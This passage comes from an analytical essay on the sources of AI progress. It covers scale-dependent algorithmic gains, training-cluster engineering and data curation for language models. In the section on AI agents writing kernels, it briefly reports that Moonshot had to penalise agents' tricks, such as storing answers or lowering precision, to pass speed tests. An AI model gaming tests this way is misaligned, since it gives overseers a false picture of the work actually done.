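Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 level on the trend for notable models, gives a total gain of about 3,360× over the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule contributes 352×, the Chinchilla correction 3.7×, and everything else only 2.6×. Because the gains multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where the first two, which together make 1,309×, account for 88% of the total.

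The reconstruction and the 22,000 figure still differ by a factor of 6.5. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the paper's first version, from November 2025, extended the curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and put the share of the same two changes at 91%. The revision changed the total much more than it changed the conclusion.

Ho and colleagues reach a very different estimate for the Transformer with their statistical model. They put its gain over earlier designs at 6.6× for a run of 10^22 FLOP and 7.2× for one of 10^25, so the gain hardly grows with the size of the run. In their main model, they assume that progress depends on the date and that scaling exponents stay the same. Versions in which the exponents change over time fitted the data about as well, so the historical data can't show which assumption is right.

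If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the measured pace of progress depends on the baseline algorithm. If a developer trained ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without improving the method, its algorithmic efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stay at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers. Someone using the LSTM baseline would conclude that the developer's researchers were making steady discoveries.

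### How reliable the reconstruction is

All the experiments took three days on eight old V100 chips. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, objects that the study extrapolates "heroically" across about five orders of magnitude. The total gain depends mostly on the gap between the two exponents, 0.067 and 0.093. If that gap is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still pass through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range.

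The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search might have found settings that let LSTMs scale better.

Other evidence suggests that they counted too few scale-dependent improvements. They treat the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2×, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that each found a larger gain that grows with compute. Their estimates differ, with one putting the gain at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20× at 10^20.

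In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found that several changes to the Transformer improve its scaling exponent. Enlarging the network during training had the biggest effect. One model trained this way, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks while using about 20 times less compute. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so other improvements since then may account for part of that reduction, but Chen and colleagues found that the efficiency gains increase with scale.

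Nobody has measured f(C) for post-training. Forethought thinks it fairly likely that reinforcement learning depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success, and small models level off at much lower performance than large ones. Today's reasoning training might have achieved little with the models of 2019.

### What this means for talent

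A published algorithmic idea helps the largest developers most. On the fitted curves, a student with 10^16 FLOP gains roughly a factor of ten from the Transformer, while a company with 10^22 FLOP gains a factor in the thousands. A researcher who moves from a university to one of the largest developers can therefore become much more productive without becoming more skilled.

Small tests can also lead teams to reject good ideas. Suppose a new design has an exponent of 0.098, the current one has 0.093, and they perform equally well at 10^19 FLOP. At 10^25 FLOP, the new design would halve the compute required. But in a test at 10^16 FLOP, it would need about 40% more compute than the current design, so most teams would drop it.

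The value of multi-query attention, a way of reducing the memory a Transformer needs, also became clear only as models grew. Josephson notes that when it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a major concern.

More compute therefore makes it easier to recognise a good idea. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. Even a terrible implementation might then beat the LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and seeing that it was better would take little research taste. The discovery took more skill in 2017, and it might have taken even more on a much smaller budget.

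Skill can make up for some of the missing compute. In the hypothetical example, the new design's reducible loss (the part above E) is 3.5% worse at 10^16 FLOP but only 1.2% worse at 10^18. A researcher who tests both sizes could notice the gap shrinking, but only if both designs are tuned well enough for a difference of one or two percent to be meaningful.

Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments are now close to frontier scale. Josephson replies that these "small" experiments have grown. One at a leading company may use hundreds of H100 chips, which is a huge amount of compute by the standards of a few years ago and far more than most outsiders can get. Both points seem right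 to me, and they imply that a company needs enough compute to see the trend, but doesn't need to train a full-sized model for every idea.

### Did researchers find what they were looking for?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Forethought estimates the slowdown using figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper. Algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, but would have risen about 155× with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the smaller gain would have come from the Transformer.

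Another possible explanation is that researchers chose to look for methods that work well in large runs because compute was growing about fourfold a year. If their compute budgets had stayed fixed, they might have looked for different methods and found more that work at a fixed size. The historical pattern would then be weak evidence of what skilled researchers could achieve without more chips.

Forethought's view is compatible with this. In this view, each level of compute opens up a new pool of possible improvements, which researchers then explore. The size of past pools is a poor guide to the size of later ones, so progress at a fixed but very high level of compute could be slower or faster than the historical record suggests.

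The main evidence against the rival explanation is that many researchers have had small budgets all along and good reason to look for methods that suit those budgets, yet the architectural changes they found add up to less than a tenfold gain in Gundlach and colleagues' tests. Ho similarly argues that if large gains at fixed compute were easy to find, someone would probably have found them already.

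Algorithmic gains at small scale look considerably larger once they include more than changes to the network's design. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall, between 2019 and 2026, in the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That is about 2.5× a year at a fixed and now very modest level of performance. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers cannot explain the fall, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that better data may explain much of it, and training time can also fall because engineers use the chips more efficiently.

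### How fast algorithms improve each year

Estimates of yearly algorithmic gains range from about 2× to 60×, largely because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues' halving time covers only pretraining and is equivalent to a gain of about 3× a year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress using METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. Within two families of models trained with fixed methods, ten times more training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The paper attributes the growth in horizons that rising compute could not explain, which came to 3.5× a year, to algorithms. This estimate includes post-training, but it depends heavily on those two families.

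Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and estimated algorithmic progress at 6× a year. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, which individually gave estimates of 4×, 5× and 20×. They had too little data to test whether algorithmic improvements save the same proportion of compute at every scale, so they assumed that they do.

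Epoch AI's figure of 10× is Ho's overall judgement after reviewing such studies, and it covers post-training and better data as well as algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a capability level, so it measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities falls. Training on a stronger model's output makes reproducing them much easier, but it does not help anyone build the first model at a new level.

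| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | not given | Pretraining loss, relative to an LSTM, as compute grows |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× | Length of software tasks |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Combined benchmark scores |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | Judgement covering all training |
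| MIRI | 16–60× | not given | Cheapest model at a given capability level |

Agreement between estimates can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that all put the halving time at six to eight months: a study of pretraining by Ho and colleagues, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on falling prices for using open models. Those prices can fall because models become cheaper to run, even if they are no cheaper to train. The two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes from a 2024 study and matches Ho and colleagues' confidence interval, so it is probably not separate evidence.

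The most useful figure for judging the contribution of talent would be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency at a fixed level of compute. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach and colleagues' results as gains of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. Measured in logarithms, the small-scale rate is 44% of the frontier rate. Economists estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A forecaster who uses the frontier rate could therefore credit researchers with more than twice what they would achieve without bigger training runs. Neither rate includes post-training, where recent progress has been fastest and where nobody has yet separated the effects of scale and new ideas.

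## How engineering skill turns chips into useful training compute

Chips do much less useful work than their specifications suggest. Many stand idle: *From Detection to Recovery* cites an analysis of Microsoft's clusters in which the median chip was busy only about 52% of the time (*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the running of a 504-chip cluster). Even a busy chip spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips. For a single training run,

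useful compute = chips × peak speed × length of run × MFU × productive share

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic while training is under way. The productive share is the fraction of the run spent on training whose results the developer keeps. The rest of the run goes to restarts, repairs and repeated work.

Suppose a company rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. At their peak of 989 trillion operations a second each, they could perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. With an MFU of 30% and a productive share of 80%, the company gets 1.8 × 10^25. If better engineers raise those figures to 42% and 95%, it gets 3.1 × 10^25, or 1.66 times as much. Without those engineers, it would need about 6,600 more chips to get the same result.

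To calculate MFU, engineers multiply the number of tokens processed per second by the FLOP each token requires, then divide by the peak speed of the chips. Each token takes about six FLOP per parameter, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text. For a model of 405 billion parameters, an H100 would process about 400 tokens a second at peak speed and about 160 at 40% MFU. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for an MFU above 40% and looking for faults if it falls below 30%.

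### Splitting a model across chips

A frontier model does not fit on one chip. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, needs about 6 terabytes of memory for its parameters and their accumulated corrections alone. The chips that trained it have 80 gigabytes each. Engineers therefore combine several ways of dividing the work:

- Data parallelism gives each copy of the model a different part of the batch. The copies then pool their corrections so that they stay identical.
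- Tensor parallelism divides each matrix of weights among several chips. The chips have to combine their partial results within every layer, so they need very fast connections.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, which pass the work along like stations on an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. It puts the sub-networks, or experts, on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

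All of these cost time. In a pipeline, the last chips have nothing to do at the start of a batch and the first have nothing to do at the end. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), engineers at Meta give the ratio of idle time to useful time as

(P − 1) / (V × M)

where P is the number of groups of chips in the pipeline, V is the number of separate pieces of the model that each group holds, and M is the number of small portions into which they cut the batch. With P = 16, V = 4 and M = 32, idle time adds 12% to the run. With M = 16 it adds 23%.

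This is one reason MFU falls as clusters grow. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384 for Llama 3, it kept the batch the same size, so each copy of the model processed half as many sequences per batch. MFU fell from 43% to 41%. It fell further, to 38%, when Meta trained on much longer texts and also had to split each text across chips.

Networks also add delays. In Meta's cluster, chips in the same server had the fastest links, and the links between large groups of servers had only a seventh of the capacity needed for every chip to communicate at full speed. The engineers kept tensor parallelism inside single servers and used the slowest links for data parallelism, where chips can request what they need in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that assigning servers at random can make a job on 512 chips two to three times slower.

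Settings that suit one model may not suit another. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's engineers used a 16-stage pipeline, spread the experts over groups of 64 chips and avoided tensor parallelism because of its overhead. They also wrote a schedule called DualPipe that shortens the idle periods.

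*Kimi K2* (2025) explains that Moonshot rejected DualPipe because it doubles the memory needed for parameters and gradients, which was too much for a model with a trillion parameters. K2 also does less attention calculation than V3, which left less time to hide the traffic between experts, so the engineers spread the experts over groups of only 16 chips. They used the same arrangement for small experiments and the main run, which also made research faster.

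Training also slows down when some experts receive more tokens than others. If one chip receives 30% more tokens than average, the others wait for it and the cluster loses almost a quarter of its speed. The risk is serious for Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model of July 2026, which uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that Moonshot's MoonEP software copies overloaded experts onto less busy chips at every step, so every chip processes exactly the same number of tokens.

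### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips calculate faster when the numbers have fewer bits. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so lower precision raises the peak speed in the formula. The gain for the whole run is smaller. If 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of operations that take up 70% of the time, training becomes about 1.5 times faster. But rounding errors can build up until the model learns worse or stops learning.

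DeepSeek-V3 was the first open large model to use an 8-bit format, FP8, for training, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). DeepSeek's engineers had two main problems to solve:

- A single very large value can force all the numbers that share its scale to be rounded coarsely. The engineers therefore gave each block of numbers, 128 wide, its own scale, so an extreme value affects only its neighbours.
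- The chips add up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, as *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) points out. DeepSeek's code moved the running totals to 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 terms.

The engineers also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. These included attention and the component that assigns tokens to experts, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). Before the main run, the engineers tried the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and the loss of accuracy relative to 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%.

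Moonshot's engineers decided not to compute in FP8 for Kimi K2, although DeepSeek had described its method seven months earlier and had also published its code for FP8 multiplication. They used FP8 only to store some intermediate results, because a preliminary study had shown a risk of worse performance. A company has to test another company's method on its own model before risking a main training run on it.

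### Failures and restarts

A typical chip runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or roughly ten years, between failures, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). In a cluster of 16,384 chips, one would fail every five or six hours. Since the chips work in step, a single failure can stop the whole job.

Meta's log for Llama 3 is the best-known record of interruptions during a training run. Over 54 days the run had 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, faulty chip memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Automation handled all but three interruptions without significant manual work, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on productive training.

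Earlier runs went much worse. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta's OPT-175B had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on just 992 chips. Llama 3 had roughly a sixth as many per chip-hour. The survey also describes a case where handling failures took 56% of the total time.

Developers limit the damage by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the full state of training. Let s be the pause for each save, t the time between saves, r the time it takes to restart, and F the average time between failures. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so the share of the run that the developer loses is approximately

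s/t + t/(2F) + r/F

The share of a training run lost to saving, redoing work and restarting is lowest when the time between saves is t = √(2sF), where s is the time a save takes and F is the average time between failures. If failures come every three hours, saving takes 30 seconds and restarting takes ten minutes, the developer does best to save every 13 minutes and loses 13% of the run. Engineers who cut the save to five seconds and the restart to three minutes reduce the loss to 5%. If the developer then buys four times as many chips of the same reliability, failures come every 45 minutes, and the loss rises to 37% with the slow system and 13% with the fast one.

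Fast restarts take a lot of work. *FFTrainer* cites a case in which 2,048 chips needed 1,000 seconds to set up communication with one another. Moonshot shortened the start-up of Kimi K2 by having each chip read part of the checkpoint from disk and share it with the others, so that the checkpoint was read only once. *GoCkpt* (2025) cites data from the Chinese company Alibaba in which a restart alone could fix 73% of failures.

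Some faults produce no error message. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes ByteRobust, a ByteDance recovery system that achieved a productive share of 97% over three months on 9,600 chips. About 13% of the failures it detected in that period gave no explicit error. ByteRobust looks for such failures by monitoring sudden jumps in the loss or in the size of the corrections, which appear only after the fault has affected training.

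A chip can also slow down without failing, which leaves thousands of others waiting for it. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that competing background programs and network problems slow training by 35% on average. Meta's engineers wrote tools that pick out the most suspicious communications between chips, and could usually find the slow chip by checking only a few.

### Loss spikes

Training can go wrong even when every chip works. In a loss spike, the model's error suddenly jumps. Sometimes the error comes back down by itself, but sometimes engineers have to restart from an earlier checkpoint and change something, which wastes the compute used since that checkpoint.

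Moonshot ran into this problem with Muon, the optimizer that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. A model trained with Muon learns more from each token than one trained with the usual optimizer, AdamW, but Muon made some of the model's internal values grow out of control. A Transformer multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, to determine how strongly one token draws on another. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest of these products soon passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to loss spikes.

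The engineers' solution, QK-Clip, acts whenever S exceeds 100 in one of the model's attention units. It multiplies the weights that produce the queries and keys by √(100/S). If S is 400, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, which cuts the product of the queries and keys to a quarter, or 100. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. After about 30% of the run, the values of S had come down to a stable range and the limit was no longer needed.

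Moonshot could use Muon at this scale only after solving a problem that had not appeared in the speedrun's small models. Its solution may not work in all cases. In *Musec* (2026), small models trained with Moonshot's version of Muon at high learning rates still oscillated, and some failed to converge. *EnergyCal* (2026) tests another remedy for spikes in mixture-of-experts models.

### Reinforcement learning at scale

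In pretraining, all the chips do similar work at the same time. Reinforcement learning is less regular because some of the model's attempts at tasks take far longer than others. If the average attempt takes ten minutes and the slowest takes an hour, a system that waits for the slowest leaves many chips idle for most of that hour.

For Kimi K2, Moonshot's engineers paused the longest attempts and resumed them in the next round. The same chips alternated between making attempts and training on them, so the engineers had to move a trillion updated parameters from the training program to the one that runs the model. They sent every parameter to the whole cluster, which moved several times more data than necessary but was simpler and faster, taking less than 30 seconds.

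Reflection trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, with an asynchronous system, in which training does not wait for every attempt to finish. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records over 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 chips. The drawback is that the model learns partly from attempts made by slightly older versions of itself.

The program that makes the attempts and the program that trains the model can also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Moonshot's engineers ignored the training signal from any token whose probability had changed too much since the model produced it, and found this essential for stable training on long tasks that involve tools (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026).

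Coding tasks also need sandboxes, which are isolated computers where the model can run programs safely. Moonshot's system for K2 could run over 10,000 at once, and the company created 51 million of them while training and evaluating K3. Its earlier sandboxes shared parts of the host machine's operating system. Aggressive agents sometimes crashed that operating system, so Moonshot's engineers switched to small virtual machines. Since a sandbox can spend 98% of its time waiting for the model, they also made it possible to pause one in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49.

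### The ceiling on systems gains

The practical limit on utilisation is below 100%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites a measurement in which an H100 running only matrix multiplication reached about 80% of its peak speed.

| Run or system | Chips | MFU | Productive share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance | 128 H100s | 56% | not given | *Deep Ignorance* |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192–16,384 H100s | 38–43% | over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
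| ByteDance's MegaScale | 12,288 | 55% | not given | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| ByteDance's ByteRobust | 9,600 | not given | 97% | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| Beam | B300s, number not given | 21% | not given | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Beam's low figure partly reflects its chips and model design, so it does not mean that its engineers were half as good as Meta's. Nvidia's B300 has more than twice the peak speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so a B300 at 21% of its peak does about as much work as an H100 at 45% to 50%. Faster chips are harder to keep supplied with data, and mixture-of-experts models like Beam require more communication for each calculation. Beam's average fell to 18% when Reflection included the slow steps after each restart.

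With an MFU of 41% and a productive share of 90%, Meta's engineers got about 37% of their chips' peak. Perfect engineering could have raised that to 80% at most, a gain of about 2.2×. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate for pretraining algorithms, researchers achieve the same gain in under ten months, and further algorithmic gains have no comparable known limit.

A developer can lose much more compute through poor engineering than it can gain by perfecting good engineering. A developer that gets 10% of its chips' peak performance has less than a third of the compute that Meta got from the same chips, and one whose training run never becomes stable gets no model. Better systems engineers are therefore much more valuable to a developer that lacks good ones than to one that already has them. Even a good team has to keep working to maintain its efficiency, because larger clusters fail more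 often and new chips and designs need new code.

Engineering also determines which algorithms a company can use in practice, and the gains from better algorithms are not capped at 100%. Moonshot found that activating one expert in 48 instead of one in eight cut the FLOP needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.69, but made the infrastructure more complicated. K3 activates only one in 56, and MoonEP's load balancing made such a sparse design practical. Open Source For You describes MoonEP as a key component in K3's 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over K2, but its contribution was indirect, because that improvement is a reduction in the FLOP needed for a given loss, and load balancing only makes the chips perform those FLOP faster.

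### Who has this knowledge, and how it spreads

Many of these problems rarely arise on small clusters. Meta's engineers dealt with 419 unexpected interruptions in under two months of training Llama 3, or one per 51,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a five-day run on 128 chips, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, would probably finish without any. *BootSeer* (2025) describes slow start-up as a problem of large industrial jobs that academic researchers do not see because their models are smaller.

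Teams learn from their own failures. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares two large training runs a month apart. In the earlier run, the developers lost a lot of progress each time they went back to a checkpoint. Before the later run, which trained a 123-billion-parameter model, they improved their software, saved more often and added a way to save before stopping a job. They lost much less progress in that run. The developers of Salamandra, a family of models of up to 40 billion parameters, resubmitted interrupted jobs by hand on a brand-new cluster. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that a standard feature of the scheduling software would have reduced this work.

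A company can reuse a working training system. Moonshot trained K2.5 with K2's infrastructure almost unchanged, and adding images to the training data reduced the infrastructure's efficiency by only about 10%. A competitor has to build its own system, hire people who have built one, or use what others publish.

Companies now publish a lot of their engineering code. DeepSeek has released its code for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between experts, and in July 2026 Moonshot released FlashKDA, its fast code for K3's attention, along with MoonEP and its sandbox software. But FlashKDA covers only the calculation of predictions. The code that calculates the corrections needed for training remains private, and the sandbox release contains no reinforcement learning code. An outside programmer's reimplementation, also called *Kimi K3*, explicitly leaves out training at cluster scale. Published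 tools save a new developer months of work, but the developer still has to fit them together and keep them running on thousands of chips.

AI agents are already doing some of the most specialised work. According to Kimi (2026), late in K3's development an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation. Kernels are the small programs that run directly on the chips, and few engineers can write very fast ones. In a test that gave each AI model up to 24 hours to speed up four kernels, K3 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 also wrote a compiler, which turns ordinary code into chip instructions. On the benchmarks the compiler supported, its output matched or beat that of Triton, a widely used compiler.

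Writing kernels suits AI agents because an automatic test can quickly check whether a new version is correct and measure how much faster it runs. Agents can practise on one chip, and developers can train them on thousands of such tasks, although Moonshot had to penalise tricks such as storing answers or lowering the precision. It is much more expensive to practise on faults that appear only when ten thousand chips work together.

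Cunningham and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI improves rapidly at specific kinds of optimisation without speeding up every kind of algorithmic progress. Systems work is a plausible example. Even if AI agents did it perfectly, they could only roughly double the useful compute a well-run developer gets from its present chips, though a badly run developer could get several times as much as it does now.

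## How knowledge of data raises what a training run achieves

A developer can train the same network on the same chips for the same time and get a much better model by changing the text it learns from. Data curation means selecting, filtering, mixing and creating that text. The leading companies keep their methods secret, so the best evidence comes from developers that publish theirs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers a newer pretraining run with about three times the compute.

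### Turning web pages into text

Most training text begins as pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A program first extracts the words from each page and discards menus and formatting. An extractor that works well on news articles can ruin equations. Open-source extractors often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, so Reflection wrote its own for Beam. Many scientific papers and textbooks are PDFs, which an AI model has to transcribe from images of the pages. These models sometimes get stuck repeating a line, so Reflection built a detector that distinguishes such loops from tables that are repetitive in the original. In Reflection's controlled experiments, cleaning these documents better helped about as much as adding more of them.

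The web also contains many copies of the same text. Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules about length, symbols, repetition, spam and language left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. To delete near-copies, someone has to decide how similar two documents must be before one is removed. Text that many sites copy also tends to be better than average, so deleting the copies removes information about quality. The team accepted that loss because it wanted to choose for itself, later, which documents the model would see more than once.

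Simple filtering rules can discard a lot of useful text. Reflection's team applied a standard set, at the usual thresholds, to the technical web text it had already chosen for Beam. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each technical subject, about 1.8 trillion in all. The team therefore sorted pages by subject first and developed separate rules for mathematics, code, science and general English. A program generated candidate rules and measured how much each one raised average quality relative to the amount of text it removed. The team then inspected what each leading candidate would delete and keep, and sometimes chose one that had scored lower.

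### Scoring quality

The next step is to score every remaining document with a classifier, a small program that estimates how useful the text will be for training. Two open projects from 2024 established this approach. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated sample pages for educational value, and a classifier learned to predict the ratings. DataComp-LM (DCLM) used a classifier that scores text by how closely it resembles good answers to questions, and compared datasets by how efficiently models learned from them.

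Reflection's staff hand-picked a set of clearly good and clearly bad pages, including tricky ones such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers both agreed poorly with the staff's judgement, scoring 0.65 and 0.52 respectively on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reflection trained its own classifier, which scored 0.91.

Agreement with staff is only a proxy, so the team also trained models. It used each classifier to rank the same English web text, repeated the best text according to the same schedule, and trained models of several sizes on the result. Only the ranking differed. To express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the team fitted the usual curve, loss = E + a/C^p, to the baseline models. If a model with the new data reaches loss L using compute C, then

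gain = (1/C) × (a/(L − E))^(1/p)

The gain is the compute the baseline would need to reach L, divided by the compute the new model used. If p were 0.1, a 3% fall in L − E would be a gain of about 1.35, the average gain Reflection measured over DCLM's classifier. The team treated compute changes of less than 5% as noise.

Reflection pretrained Beam with roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on 6,144 chips. If the gain of 1.35 held at that size, a company using DCLM's classifier would need about 2,150 more chips to match Beam's loss on web text in the same time. That gain applies only to general web text, and English web pages made up 35% of the training mixture, so the gain for the whole model was presumably smaller.

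### Choosing the mixture

Developers also decide how much of the training text should be code, science, encyclopedias or ordinary web pages. Ettinger and colleagues chose these proportions by training swarms of tiny models, each on a different random mixture. Their rule of thumb for 24 web topics is about 120 models, each with 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts performance on each task from the proportions, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. By my calculation, training such a swarm takes about one sixteen-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

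The chosen mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. In models with 1 billion parameters, it lowered the average error across 54 tasks by 0.056 bits per byte of correct answer, although results got worse on 13 of them.

A program found these proportions, but they depended on the tasks people had chosen. When the researchers put more weight on coding or mathematics, they got different mixtures. They also needed a measure that works for tiny models, which score no better than chance on many benchmarks. They used the probability the model gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers.

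### Ordering the data by stage

Developers keep some of their best data for midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, compared with more than 5 trillion in pretraining. Many good sources are too small to matter among trillions of tokens but can make up a large part of a shorter stage. Developers also hold back question-and-answer data because it affects benchmark scores so much that adding it earlier would obscure the effects of other sources in experiments.

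To test a source, Ettinger and colleagues typically continued training an existing model on 5 billion tokens from the source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with a model that got 10 billion tokens of web text. For mathematics alone, they considered 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five. If every run used a 7-billion-parameter model, the 80 runs took about 3% of the compute needed to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model. They then tested promising sources together in full 100-billion-token trials, because sources that help separately may not help when combined.

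The team developed its recipe on models of up to 7 billion parameters. In these comparisons only the data changed:

| Change in the data | Tokens | Scores before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples in place of some web text | 5 billion | School maths (GSM8K) 18.4 → 26.8; programming (HumanEval) 7.9 → 19.5; exam questions (MMLU) 55.2 → 53.7 |
| Quiz questions made from Reddit posts in place of half the web text | 10 billion | MMLU 55.6 → 58.8; GSM8K 22.4 → 21.2 |
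| Instruction and reasoning examples included | 100 billion | Maths 43.1 → 48.7; code 23.3 → 24.4 |
| A maths, code and reasoning mix in place of a question-answering mix | 100 billion | Maths 27.5 → 60.8; code 11.9 → 35.6; general questions 72.5 → 65.9 |

Most of these changes improved some of the model's abilities and weakened others, so the team had to decide which mattered most. It accepted scores a few points lower in mathematics and code and chose a mixture that kept general knowledge.

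Interpreting benchmark scores also takes experience. In one trial, the GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0 because the model had learned to print special markers that separate the turns of a chat in its training data. The markers interfered with the program that reads the model's answers. Leaked test questions can cause the opposite error by making scores too high. Some existing datasets contained complete benchmark test sets, and removing those test sets lowered the scores on several benchmarks. But the GSM8K score rose after the team removed the leaked questions, even though the entire test set had leaked.

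### Synthetic data

When good text is scarce, developers have AI models write more of it. The Olmo team took the 7,500 training problems that accompany the MATH benchmark, generated 100 variations of each, and added solutions written as programs and as conversations. In a test run, this raised scores by 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 points on GSM8K, another math benchmark. The GSM8K gain is better evidence of a general improvement because the generated problems imitated those in MATH.

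However, generated text often doesn't help. The team tried five parts of Nvidia's synthetic Nemotron dataset, and four did worse than natural text. The useful part consisted of varied questions and answers, while the others included summaries and lists of facts that another model had extracted.

Reflection's staff turned derivations in research papers into problems by giving the context and leaving out the result. They compared the answers with the source or checked them by running code, and sent failures back to be fixed. They also used several models to write and check the material, so that no single model's quirks would dominate.

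### Tasks with graders

For reinforcement learning, the data consists of tasks and a way to grade attempts at them. A task is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each task and training reinforces those that beat the others. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the eight attempts have only an 8% chance of including both a success and a failure. At a success rate of 50%, the chance is over 99%.

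When preparing computational problems for Beam's midtraining, Reflection's staff measured how often the current model solved each one and chose problems near the limit of its ability. When the success rate was very low, they sometimes checked whether the problem was unclear. They had to adjust the selection as the model improved, so even a good collection of tasks goes out of date.

Graders need the same care. If 5% of a model's attempts are correct, and the grader accepts all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones, nearly half the attempts that training reinforces are wrong. For programming problems without tests, Reflection's staff built tests from cases where several solutions agreed, then confirmed that trusted solutions passed and known wrong ones failed.

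Small training runs are less informative here, because a small model may never solve a hard task. Leaked data can also mislead researchers. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless rewards worked as well as correct ones, because the benchmark had leaked into the model's midtraining data. A researcher could easily conclude from such a result that a worthless grader was good.

### How compute affects the choice of data

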